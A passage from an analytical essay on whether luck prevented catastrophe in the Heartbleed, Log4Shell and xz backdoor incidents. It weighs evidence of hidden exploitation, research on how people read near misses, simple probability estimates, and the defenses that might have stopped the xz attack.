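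Schneier's conclusion is certainly true in a looser sense. SolarWinds was a successful backdoor in widely used software, and he puts the number of affected networks at 14,000. But investigators eventually found it. Schneier means successful backdoors that nobody has found, so he can't be expected to name any.

### The approaches to OpenJS

On 15 April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) provided some evidence for the third step by describing an approach that resembled the one on xz. Robin Bender Ginn ran the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts popular projects written in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Omkhar Arasaratnam ran the Open Source Security Foundation.

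The OpenJS Foundation received a series of similar emails under different names, with overlapping addresses linked to GitHub accounts. They urged it to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", without naming any. The sender or senders also wanted to become maintainers of the project, though they had done little work on it. The foundation gave none of them special access. Its staff then recognised a similar pattern in two other popular JavaScript projects, which it doesn't host, and reported their concerns to OpenJS leaders and to CISA.

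According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the emails arrived over about six months, before the xz backdoor became public, so the senders weren't imitating it. Brian Fox of Sonatype thought the senders had been clumsier than Jia Tan. Arasaratnam said that the investigation was continuing and that he didn't yet understand their motives. He expected that other projects might discover past attempts once they looked.

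The alert does not name the projects or the senders. No later public account seems to have identified them or established that they meant to plant malicious code. People have other reasons for wanting to run a well-known project, such as reputation or a line on a CV, and some of them are pushy. The use of related accounts under several names is harder to explain innocently, but it is still far from showing that anyone planned a backdoor.

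Commentators overstated the case. The xz backdoor is "likely not an isolated incident" in the alert's subheading, but only "may not be" one in its opening sentence. Three days later, Schneier (2024) introduced the alert in *Other Attempts to Take Over Open Source Projects* with the words "Surprising no one, the incident is not unique".

The OpenJS case also doesn't show that such attempts succeed. Luck had little to do with the outcome, because the foundation had rules about who gets access and people who applied them to turn the senders away. But one of Schneier's readers said OpenJS was a poor target because several visible developers were involved. The reader worried more about overworked developers whose projects need only occasional maintenance, and who might welcome new help in what looked like an emergency. If someone took over such a project, nobody might be left to issue an alert.

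Another reader recalled an older attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux. The code used a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, so what looked like a check on whether the user was the administrator would have made the user the administrator. Someone spotted it at about the time it went in. The case supports Schneier's belief that xz was not the first attempt, but like the OpenJS attempt, it failed. Public evidence of such attempts will always consist mostly of failures and of successes that later came to light.

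### The warnings that nobody applied to Log4j

Log4Shell involved a different sort of luck. The first person to find the flaw happened to be a security engineer who reported it privately, though the discovery itself was not an accident.

A 2016 Black Hat talk disclosed the attack technique, and the vulnerable Log4j code was already public. As far as anyone knows, nobody applied the technique to Log4j until 2021.

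Attackers go to the same conferences as defenders and read the same papers, so nothing about the published research made an honest engineer more likely to find the Log4j flaw first. If a criminal group or an intelligence service had connected the research to Log4j in 2016, it could have used the flaw quietly for five years before anyone at Alibaba reported it to Apache. The episode also counts heavily against the idea that bugs are found quickly when code has many readers.

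One reason not to take this argument too far is that the connection may have been hard to see. If thousands of defenders missed it for five years, attackers probably had trouble seeing it too, and the delay protected the public as well as exposing it.

The second is hindsight. Sandman (2014), a risk communication specialist, points out that experts look for missed warnings after every serious accident and almost always find some, but they don't catalogue the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. Security conferences produce many talks on dangerous features of common software, and the 2016 talk stands out now because of what happened in 2021. Judging whether the Log4j developers should have acted on it would require knowing how many equally alarming talks weren't followed by a serious incident.

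The discovery of Heartbleed owed less to luck, because Mehta and the engineers at Codenomicon were deliberately testing OpenSSL. Pessimists can still say that both searches came two years late, and that an attacker could have done the same at any point during that time.

### How people read a near miss

If luck did save the internet, people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, recommended research on this problem by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, who define a near miss as an event that had a real prospect of ending in disaster but, by chance, did not. For example, a hurricane may weaken just before it reaches a city, or a few trees may happen to stop a mudslide from hitting a house.

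*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two studies. In the first, participants who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers told them the probability of damage, and varied it, so that they didn't have to guess the risk from past experience. The near-miss effect was still strong.

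The effect appeared in specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as in members of the public. According to a press release on Newswise, both groups of participants chose less insurance after a near miss, and in some cases none.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished between resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, and vulnerable near misses, which they see as disasters that almost happened. The researchers tested the difference in three settings: a household deciding whether to flee a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. In all three, people who saw the near miss as resilient underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. Those who saw it as vulnerable were more willing to take precautions.

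In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) gave one group no information about earlier storms, told a second about a near miss that did no harm, and told a third about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The second group took fewer precautions than either of the others. Its members were not more inclined to take risks in general, but they felt more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices.

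Sandman's summary of the research is less encouraging than the 2012 paper. He reports that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near miss. If so, stressing how close the disaster came cancels the false comfort but doesn't make people more careful than they were to begin with. He makes an exception for vivid, frightening events such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which the public took as a disaster even though very little radiation escaped. The xz backdoor, which was noticed because of an extra half second of processor time, was not vivid in that way.

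Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that a near miss changes how bad people expect the next event to be, more than how likely they think it is. If that carries over to software, a company that got through Log4Shell unharmed may expect a similar flaw and still not prepare for it, because it expects to be unharmed again.

Misplaced optimism may have reduced funding for open-source security. Schneier writes that big technology companies pledged $30 million for it after Log4Shell and never delivered the money. However, Ginn and Arasaratnam describe a programme funded by Microsoft, Google and Amazon that pays for security work on important projects. The companies may also have broken the pledge for other reasons, such as a change of budget.

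The laboratory effect may not be strong outside the laboratory. Dillon's article cites a 1998 study of Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which both threatened the coast of South Carolina in 1996. Bertha turned away and struck North Carolina. The researchers expected that people who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha might ignore the warnings about Fran, but the earlier evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions.

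The research also has a more basic limit. It shows how people misread near misses, but it can't determine whether chance prevented disaster with Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz. In an experiment, the researchers write the scenario, so they know that chance prevented the disaster and that a participant who feels reassured is mistaken. The xz backdoor was a real event, so they can't assume the same about it. If routine checks would have stopped the backdoor a few weeks later, people who saw the episode as a sign of resilience were right.

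Sandman describes a situation in which it is rational to feel reassured by near misses. A safety engineer who knows how often near misses turn into accidents will rightly treat each one as a warning. Someone who doesn't know the ratio learns about it from experience, and a long run of near misses without an accident is evidence that accidents are rare. His example is a tank that has "almost exploded" hundreds of times and never has. Three scares in ten years are a much shorter run. Also, everyone at the plant would know if the tank had exploded, whereas a thief who copied a server's secret key through Heartbleed may have left nothing for the server's owner to notice.

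## How much harm was done, and how much would have been seen

Optimists and pessimists disagree about why Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor led to no disaster, but both assume that none occurred. That assumption is safe for damage that stops machines, because their owners would have noticed, but much weaker for theft, which can leave a machine working normally.

### What would count as a catastrophe

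The usual yardstick for a disaster in shared software is NotPetya, a destructive program that the Russian military released in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, but it had no working way to unlock them. Bad.Technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage* reports that it got into companies through MeDoc, a widely used Ukrainian accounting package, then spread through their networks with the help of stolen administrator passwords.

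The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Information Security Buzz's *NotPetya* (2019) puts the damage at $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that ports closed around the world and that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. Fortune (2018) suggests that most of that loss came from replacing tens of thousands of computers. Yet the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

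The 2020 backdoor in SolarWinds' network-management software did a different kind of harm. The intruders wanted to read their victims' files, so they had good reason to keep the machines running. Their code lay dormant for up to two weeks on each new machine. SolarWinds said that up to 18,000 customers had installed the infected update, and the US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to exploit.

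A reasonable definition of catastrophe should cover both visible damage and secret access. The damage could be several billion dollars in losses or a halt to essential services at many organisations at once, as with NotPetya. The access could be to dozens of important organisations, as with SolarWinds. The theft of one company's customer records would not qualify, however many customers it had. Others might draw the line elsewhere, but they have to draw it before they look at the cases, or almost any outcome can pass as a narrow escape.

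### Whether anyone used Heartbleed before April 2014

The best evidence comes from old recordings of network traffic. Durumeric and colleagues had access to recordings from three research networks in California, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a national supercomputing centre and the International Computer Science Institute. A colleague also provided recordings from a honeypot, a machine set up to attract attacks, in Amazon's cloud. They extended a traffic-analysis program to recognise heartbeat messages and searched for requests that looked like attacks. They could search encrypted sessions too, because the type and size of a heartbeat message stay readable.

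"The Matter of Heartbleed" reports no attack on any of the four networks up to and including 7 April 2014, the day of the disclosure. This counts against the worst fears, but the recordings have large gaps.

The Berkeley laboratory's recordings go back furthest, covering February and March of 2012 and 2013 and the period from 23 January 2014. The flawed OpenSSL came out on 14 March 2012, so the laboratory had traffic for about 152 of the 754 days between release and disclosure, or a fifth. The honeypot started recording in November 2013, which raises the combined coverage to at most about 235 days. None of the four had recordings from April 2012 to January 2013, or from April to October 2013.

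An attacker who scanned the whole internet once, on a random day, would have had about a four-in-five chance of not appearing in the laboratory's recordings, but one who did it every month would almost certainly have appeared. Sustained mass scanning before the disclosure is therefore unlikely. In their study, Durumeric and colleagues claim only that nobody scanned widely during the periods they could check.

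The researchers' traffic records are almost no help in judging whether an attacker used the flaw against chosen targets. In the last three weeks of April, after the flaw became public, 692 machines tried to exploit it on the three networks the researchers were then watching, but only three of those machines tried all three networks. The Berkeley laboratory blocks scanners aggressively, which explains some of this, but only 11 sources appeared on both of the networks that didn't block them. An intelligence service that used the flaw against one foreign ministry's mail server would have had no reason to touch a research laboratory in California.

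Two people did report older traces of possible Heartbleed attacks. EFF, an American digital-rights group, looked into both reports in the week of the disclosure and thought the first was probably a false alarm caused by masscan, a harmless scanning program. According to Wikipedia's *Heartbleed*, the way masscan breaks off connections leaves the same messages in a server's log as a Heartbleed attack.

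The other report is harder to dismiss. Terrence Koeman had packet recordings on magnetic tape from November 2013 that contained a heartbeat request with contradictory lengths. The bytes were identical to those in the demonstration attack that circulated after the disclosure. They came from two addresses that seemed to belong to a network of hijacked machines trying to record conversations in public chat rooms. EFF thought this made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals, and asked other network operators to search their own recordings. The honeypot was recording for at least part of that month and captured nothing similar, but an attacker interested in chat servers might never have contacted it. One person's tapes are limited evidence, though they are the most specific evidence of early use.

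Four days after the disclosure, Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had regularly used it to gather intelligence. Wittes (2014), in *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed---Unless it Didn't*, presented the report alongside the government's response that evening. The NSA said it had not known of the flaw until it became public. The Director of National Intelligence said the same of the whole federal government, which itself relied on OpenSSL, and added that any agency that found such a flaw would have told the OpenSSL developers.

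For Bloomberg's claim to be true, the NSA must have found the flaw within about four weeks of its release. That is possible, since the code had been public since the end of 2011 and an agency with enough staff could have read every change to OpenSSL, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a quick discovery. The denial was unusually broad and left little room for a reading that was technically true but misleading. But intelligence agencies have reasons to deny such things, and the Director's statement allowed for keeping a flaw secret where there was a "clear national security or law enforcement need". The denial seems more likely to be true than the report, but neither came with evidence that an outsider could check.

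### Known victims of Heartbleed

The first attack that Durumeric and colleagues recorded came from a machine at the University of Latvia, twenty-one and a half hours after the flaw was announced. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts, but this greatly overstates the number of attacks because two-thirds came from a single public service that let people test whether a website was vulnerable. Seven attackers succeeded, against twelve machines, not counting the honeypot, which was deliberately vulnerable.

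An early attack on the Canada Revenue Agency is among the best documented cases of Heartbleed being exploited. Someone took the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers over six hours, according to CTV News. The agency had closed its online services on 8 April after learning that they were vulnerable, and it extended the tax deadline to 5 May. Within days, the police charged an engineering student. The agency said it had found no other break-in before or after.

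Heartbleed's role in the largest breach linked to it is much less certain. In August 2014 Community Health Systems, one of the biggest hospital groups in the US, disclosed that intruders had stolen data on about 4.5 million patients, including names, birth dates and social security numbers. The next day the security consultant Kennedy (2014) wrote in *CHS Hacked via Heartbleed Vulnerability* that the intruders had got in through Heartbleed. By his account, they read employees' login details from the memory of a Juniper device that provided remote access, logged in as those employees, and worked their way to a patient database.

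Kennedy's blog post cites one anonymous source close to the investigation. A day later, he cited several to Reuters (Finkle and Kurane, 2014, *hospital breach biggest yet to exploit Heartbleed bug*). The investigators declined to comment, Juniper had no immediate comment, and Reuters couldn't reach the hospital group. eWeek's *Heartbleed May Be to Blame for Chinese Health Care Hack* (2014) noted that neither the group nor its investigators had said publicly how the intruders got in. Kennedy's account is plausible, because Juniper had no advance warning of the flaw and needed time to produce a fix.

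If Kennedy's source had kept quiet, the breach would have been recorded as a hospital hack of unknown cause. Companies usually have to tell people when their data is stolen, but seldom have to tell the public which flaw the thief used. Other breaches that spring may have started the same way without the victims disclosing it or even finding out.

The known harm is still far below NotPetya's. Wikipedia cites an eWeek estimate of $500 million as a starting point for Heartbleed's total cost, about a twentieth of the figure for NotPetya. Much of the documented cost was for clean-up. Website operators cancelled about as many security certificates in three months as in the previous three years, and the internet company Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic from cancelling its customers' certificates would cost about $400,000 a month.

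### Log4Shell attacks and the missing count

The earliest known use of Log4Shell was on 1 December 2021, eight days before the flaw became public. It may not have been an attack. A technology company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had seen two days of activity that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration code. The Board also reviewed classified government information and industry data, and found no other sign that anyone, including attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used the flaw before 9 December.

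That is a broader search than anyone made for Heartbleed. A Log4j attack also arrives as a line of text, which other programs along the way may well have recorded. But the flaw had been in released versions of Log4j since 2014, and few organisations keep such records for seven years. So the Board's result is fairly good evidence about the last months before disclosure, but poor evidence about years as early as 2016.

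*The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) used four network telescopes, which record traffic arriving at unused internet addresses, and found that scanning for the flaw began on the day of disclosure and spiked about a week later. By the fifth day, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

Counting attempts doesn't show how many succeeded or how many attackers there were. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports 704,407 connections carrying the attack between December 2021 and October 2025, on only 209 addresses in India. More than half came in 2023 from just six addresses in Poland. The telescope doesn't run Log4j, so all these attempts failed. Some of the senders were probably security companies looking for vulnerable machines to warn about, and many defenders told the Board they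 could not tell researchers from attackers.

When the Board reported on 11 July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It warned readers not to make too much of this, because no authoritative source tracked exploitation across industries or countries, many organisations didn't record whether an attacker had used Log4j, and those that did rarely had to report it. The Board did hear of smaller incidents. One security company had investigated several ransomware cases that involved the flaw between January and March 2022, and others had seen state-backed groups using it.

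The Board's statement was already becoming outdated when it was published. From mid-June to mid-July of that year, CISA's staff were dealing with intruders who had entered a US federal agency through Log4Shell on an unpatched server. The public learned of this months later, in November, from CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022). The intruders had installed cryptocurrency-mining software and moved on to other machines. According to Government Technology's *CISA ALERT*, they may have been there since February, so the break-in may have gone undetected for months. SecurityWeek has since reported that groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Turkey all added Log4Shell to their tools.

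Official records lag behind attacks on other flaws too. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, ran about 300 decoy servers at a time in Amazon's cloud for two years and identified attacks on 63 recently published vulnerabilities. In half of the cases, the decoys recorded attacks more than 30 days before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. CISA added Log4Shell much faster, but that flaw had received wide press coverage.

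Attackers also often know about a flaw before the public does. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance found that most of the vulnerabilities attackers used most often in 2023 had first been used before disclosure, compared with less than half in 2022. These lists cover only the most heavily used flaws, so the share for all serious flaws must be lower. Even so, secret use of Heartbleed or Log4Shell would not have been unusual, and the lack of confirmed cases isn't enough to conclude that it didn't happen.

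The xz backdoor has no publicly known victims. Because it acted before login, ordinary login records would not have shown an intrusion. But few machines ever had it, and using it widely would have risked exposing it before it reached the servers it was meant for. "Little or no harm" is therefore easier to believe of xz than of Heartbleed or Log4Shell.

None of the three did nearly as much harm as NotPetya. There is no good evidence that Heartbleed or Log4Shell gave anyone secret access on the scale of SolarWinds, but the available records would probably not show it if they had.

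### The disasters missing from the list

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz appear together so often partly because they ended well. A list of failures in shared software chosen by how much damage they did would be very different, and would include NotPetya, SolarWinds and the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's software protects Windows machines from attack. The update made them crash, with no attacker involved, and many would not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, whereas Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor were each in circulation for far longer.

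| Event | Shared component | Reach | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukrainian accounting software | Companies in Europe, Asia and the Americas | About $10 billion |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Network-management software | Up to 18,000 customers received the backdoor; about 100 companies and nine US agencies exploited | No agreed total; mainly stolen information |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software | 8.5 million Windows machines | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, by the insurer Parametrix's estimate |

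These were closed commercial products, whereas the original three were free software. That distinction is fair, but the list also omits a serious failure involving free software. Singh and colleagues mention the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, as another failure that came through a third-party component, in this case Apache Struts, a free Java framework maintained by the same foundation as Log4j. A fix had been available for about two months when the intruders got in, and they took data on roughly 147 million people. The breach affected one company, so it falls below the threshold for a catastrophe, but few would describe it as a sign of resilience.

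How the harm spread may matter more than who owned the code. NotPetya, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike reached their victims through software updates, which customers install because they trust the supplier. An attacker using Heartbleed or Log4Shell had to find and attack each machine while defenders were patching. The xz backdoor was in free software, but it would have spread like the SolarWinds backdoor, through routine updates, in this case from Debian or Red Hat. If it had reached their stable releases, SolarWinds would have been a better guide to the consequences than Heartbleed.

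The second list has the opposite bias, since it includes events because they did damage. Combining the two lists to conclude that half of all such events end in disaster would be meaningless. To calculate a usable rate, someone would have to select events without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every flaw with the top severity rating in the thousand most widely used components. They would then have to trace what happened in each case, including the ones nobody remembers.

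### What three survivals can prove

If we generously assume that Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz were a fair sample, and that each had the same chance q of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving all three is (1 − q)³.

| Chance of catastrophe per event (q) | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 63% | 5% |

Statisticians commonly reject a value of q, the chance of catastrophe per event, if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − q)³ = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. Three survivals therefore rule out only values above about 63%, and hardly anyone believed the chance was that high to begin with.

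The record still gives some information about values below that limit. Three survivals are 5.8 times as likely if the chance per event is 10% as if it is 50% (0.729 against 0.125). Someone who thought those two values equally plausible beforehand should now put about 85% on the lower one. It is more useful to know whether the chance is nearer 10% or 1%, because a one-in-ten risk every few years would justify far more spending than a one-in-a-hundred risk. But three survivals are only 1.3 times as likely at 1% as at 10%. It would take 29 survivals in a row to rule out a 10% chance by the same convention, and 299 to rule out 1%.

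The way the cases were chosen weakens even this conclusion. If people had picked the three cases only because they ended well, all three would be survivals whatever the value of q, and we could learn nothing about q from the calculation. The choice probably depended only partly on how the cases ended. Anyone listing the worst flaws in free software would include Heartbleed and Log4Shell for their reach alone, but xz is famous because someone stopped it.

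The three events were also not independent, so surviving all of them is weaker evidence than surviving three unrelated events would be. Heartbleed led to new funding and testing tools, and governments had gained practice from an earlier emergency before Log4Shell. The same few cloud companies protect a large share of the world's servers each time, so their competence helps in every case and a failure on their part could affect several.

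The three incidents also tested different things. Heartbleed and Log4Shell tested how much damage attackers would do while defenders rushed to patch systems. The xz backdoor was caught before that stage, so it is better treated as a test of detection. Excluding xz leaves two survivals, which rule out only a chance of catastrophe above 78%.

Future attackers may also be faster. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, describes an AI system that produced working attacks for 51% of the vulnerabilities published in 2024 and 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Such a system would have made little difference to Log4Shell, which was already very easy to exploit. But defenders would lose much of their head start on flaws that used to take an expert days to exploit.

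The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would have been noticed. If the chance of noticing one is s, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in three events is (1 − qs)³, and the limit on q rises from 63% to 63% divided by s. For something like NotPetya, s is practically 1, so the limit stays at about 63%. For secret access like that at SolarWinds, which was discovered because one victim happened to be a security firm, s could easily be a half. The limit would then be above 100%, so three apparent survivals could not rule out that all three events had ended in hidden catastrophes.

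## Whether the xz backdoor would have been caught without Andres Freund

Schneier's argument holds only if nothing else would have exposed the xz backdoor in time. Jia Tan had asked both Fedora and Ubuntu to take an infected version. Fedora 40 came out on 23 April 2024 and Ubuntu 24.04 two days later. If Freund had ignored the slow logins, other people would have had about four weeks to find the backdoor before it shipped in these final releases. They could still have found it later, but by then the attacker could have been using it.

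### The memory errors at Red Hat

On 4 March, more than three weeks before Freund's warning, a developer of the performance-monitoring software PCP told Fedora, the distribution that Red Hat sponsors, that about 130 of PCP's roughly 1,000 automated tests had started failing over the weekend (Scott, 2024, *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*). He suspected the new version of liblzma. Valgrind, the memory checker that had also flagged the library in Freund's PostgreSQL tests, reported the errors.

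Richard Jones, who looked after xz at Fedora, ran Valgrind on some of xz's own tests and found nothing wrong. But by late afternoon, within a day of the first report, he could produce the errors with a one-line program that only loaded the library. The output included the name of the function through which the backdoor started.

Jones got the tests passing again, as most packagers would have done. He rebuilt the library without ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose the fastest version of a function when a program starts. In a message to Fedora's developers, Jones (2024) said they were "still not quite sure what is going on here" and asked for better traces. Because the backdoor needed ifunc, his workaround probably disabled the backdoor in Fedora for a few days, though he didn't know it was there.

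Jia Tan then removed this chance of discovery. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, with a plausible explanation. The next day, Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files that contained the backdoor, and said the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours. Jones noted that it solved the problem, and Fedora closed Scott's report less than six days after he opened it.

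After the disclosure, another developer read the supposed fix and doubted he would have found it suspicious. He thought he should have, because there was no good reason for such an error to appear only under Valgrind. But Valgrind has a known problem with ifunc, so a false alarm was believable. On Valgrind's mailing list, Mark W. (2024) asked users to always investigate such errors. Freund told Leventhal and Cantrill that, in hindsight, his Valgrind output would have been enough to expose the problem, but that he had silenced the warning at first.

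Fedora saw the errors because it had recently started compiling its programs with frame pointers, which help engineers trace which function called which. As Freund understands it, the attacker had assumed a memory layout without them, so the backdoor's code wrote to the wrong place. Freund used the same setting because it makes performance easier to measure. Optimists can fairly count the use of this setting as preparation. Even so, capable people investigated conspicuous errors and missed the backdoor because they relied on the attacker for the fix.

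### Crashes, test versions and security teams

Gentoo users saw crashes on the day version 5.6.0 came out. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) attributes the crashes to faults in the backdoor. Cox thinks an unintentional bug in the ifunc code caused them, and Jia Tan's fix on 5 March seems to have been genuine. Cox's explanation is more convincing, because Gentoo's OpenSSH never had the link that the backdoor exploited. If Cox is right, anyone who investigated the crashes would have come close to the backdoor but stopped after finding the unintentional bug.

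Staged release, in which a distribution gives new software to testers first, gives more time to find problems before wider release and puts the software in front of people who know how to investigate oddities. It still relies on those people to detect a problem. Debian added xz 5.6.0 to its development branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. Freund was running the development branch, so his discovery is partly a success for this practice.

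Time to catch the backdoor was running out, though. Several accounts with no other online presence backed Hans Jansen's request that Debian take xz 5.6.1, which Debian did on 27 March, the day before Freund's private warning. Freund told the podcast he wasn't sure he would have worked out the problem if 5.6.1 had arrived earlier.

Without Freund, the slow logins would probably still have been there for others to notice. But his server's fairly slow processor exaggerated the delay, which would have been shorter on his laptop. He had also disabled password logins. Had they been enabled, he could easily have assumed that the server was taking time to check passwords. A later version of the backdoor might have cut the delay to a few milliseconds, and Freund doubted that anyone would have noticed soon in that case.

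Security staff might also have found the backdoor by reading the code. Mueller reports that SUSE had noticed a change in the cryptographic key used to sign xz releases. Few other developers had vouched for the new key, which could have raised an alarm, but SUSE accepted it because Collin had signed it. Every formal check on Jia Tan's identity depended on Collin, the maintainer whose trust Jia Tan had won.

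The hint that SUSE's team received a few days before the disclosure matters more. Mueller doesn't say who gave it. If it came from somebody who had noticed the problem independently, the backdoor was about to be exposed anyway, much as Heartbleed was when Codenomicon found it. But the hint more likely came indirectly from Freund, who had been investigating for several days, since Mueller gives him sole credit for preventing worse. In that case, it isn't evidence that anyone else would have caught the backdoor.

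Freund thinks the most realistic alternative was that somebody would have found the backdoor while investigating a break-in, after the attacker had begun using it. The SolarWinds compromise was discovered in roughly this way. By then, the xz attacker would have had at least one victim.

### The change that may have hurried the attacker

In late January 2024, the developers of systemd discussed making their library load compression code only when needed. A contributor proposed this change for liblzma on 29 February, and the project accepted it on 5 March. The change would have kept liblzma out of OpenSSH on most of the affected systems, which would have defeated the attack in its existing form.

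The systemd change would have missed the April releases, because the next version of systemd came out in June. An attacker could also have looked for another route into OpenSSH. The change is therefore better evidence that the backdoor would have been useful only briefly than that it would have failed.

Freund suspects that the change made the attackers rush. They added the infected test files less than a day before the release of 5.6.0, and a test that used them appeared only in 5.6.1. The dates only partly support this, because the formal proposal came five days after 5.6.0. Only the January discussion could have hurried that release, though the proposal could have hurried the repairs.

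Technical constraints also help explain the login delay, which need not have come from haste. Linux distributions commonly make a table of function addresses read-only once a program has started, so that attackers can't redirect functions later. The backdoor had to act before then, when it couldn't call ordinary library functions, and this took a lot of complicated code. The code was slower still because it looked up many more names than it needed, each disguised in a way that slowed the lookup. Freund estimated that the necessary part alone would have added perhaps tens of milliseconds.

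He said the episode had made him value such protections more, even imperfect ones, because an attacker who has to work around them is easier to notice. The best argument against calling the discovery pure luck is that engineers had added the read-only table to obstruct attackers, and it contributed to the symptom that exposed the backdoor.

### How weak alarms combine

None of these routes was reliable, but several unreliable alarms can add up to a good one. Let q now stand for the chance that a single alarm leads somebody to the backdoor. The chance that one alarm fails is 1 − q. If there are n alarms and they work independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of a catch is

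1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If five independent ways of detecting the backdoor each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 41%. At 30% each, it is 83%. Someone who dismisses each one in turn as unlikely to work can therefore badly underestimate the chance that the backdoor would have been caught.

But the alarms around xz were far from independent. Version 5.6.1 stopped the Valgrind warnings wherever people installed it, and packagers at different distributions all trusted the same maintainer. Suppose the backdoor was equally likely to be noisy, giving each alarm a 55% chance of catching it, or quiet, giving each a 5% chance. The average is still 30% per alarm. Five alarms would catch the noisy version 98% of the time and the quiet one 23% of the time, or 60% overall, compared with 83% if the alarms were independent. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the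 chance would be 30%, the same as for one alarm.

Somebody else could have caught the backdoor in the four weeks before the April releases in three ways that seem worth counting: by looking into the slow logins, reading the changes in the new version closely, or comparing the release files with the public code. If each had a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of a catch would be 27%. At 20% each, it would be about 49%. The 10% and 20% figures are guesses, but the estimates would have to be fairly generous to make a catch before the releases more likely than not.

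Detection was much more likely over a longer period. Freund didn't think the backdoor would have lasted for years, although he wavered. Mueller wrote that others would probably have ignored the slowdown for "months to years". Luck probably explains why somebody found the backdoor before it reached its targets, but somebody would probably have found it eventually unless the attacker had made it harder to notice and used it sparingly.

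### Which safeguards would have stopped it

Two weeks after the disclosure, Lins and colleagues considered how each standard safeguard might have interrupted the attack. They called their analysis preliminary and speculative, and did not test any of the safeguards against xz.

A rule that a second person must approve every change would have been an obstacle, but xz had only one other maintainer, Collin, and according to Hamer and colleagues he was taking a break from the internet when the backdoor went in. Requiring proof of identity would have made it harder to invent a volunteer, though an attacker can steal an identity or bribe its owner. Stronger login security would not have helped, because Jia Tan was using an account with legitimate access.

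Lins and colleagues also recommended that distributions build software directly from a project's public code. They looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on, and only 10 used a source file generated automatically from that code. For nine, they couldn't tell exactly where the code came from. But Freund shared Mueller's view that the attacker could have hidden the whole backdoor in the public code.

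Isolation is harder to get around. A program can run a compression library in a separate process with few permissions, as web browsers do with risky components, so that a corrupted library can't alter the rest of the program. This would have limited the damage from the xz backdoor even if nobody had recognised it. The main obstacle is the work of designing the separation for each program.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) applies isolation earlier, to the process that turns source code into a program. The xz build had no legitimate reason to take program code from test files. When each phase of the build runs in a sandbox without access to material from other phases, the backdoor never gets into the library. This defense addresses xz more specifically than most, but its designers already knew how the attack worked.

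Hamer and colleagues took a broader approach. They broke the SolarWinds, Log4j and xz incidents down into attack techniques, using 106 published reports, and matched these with 73 protective measures from ten well-known security frameworks. Twenty-nine of the measures countered at least one technique used against xz. The frameworks varied widely in how many of the 29 they included:

| Framework | Share of the xz-relevant measures included |
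|---|---|
| NIST 800-161 (US government) | 69% |
| SSDF (US government) | 59% |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | 14% |
| SLSA | 7% |

A measure that counters one technique wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack. For example, the study's highest-ranked measure is to give people only the access their role requires, but Jia Tan's role required the power to publish releases. None of the ten frameworks included support for keeping open-source projects sustainable, the measure that comes closest to addressing the weakness the attacker exploited first.

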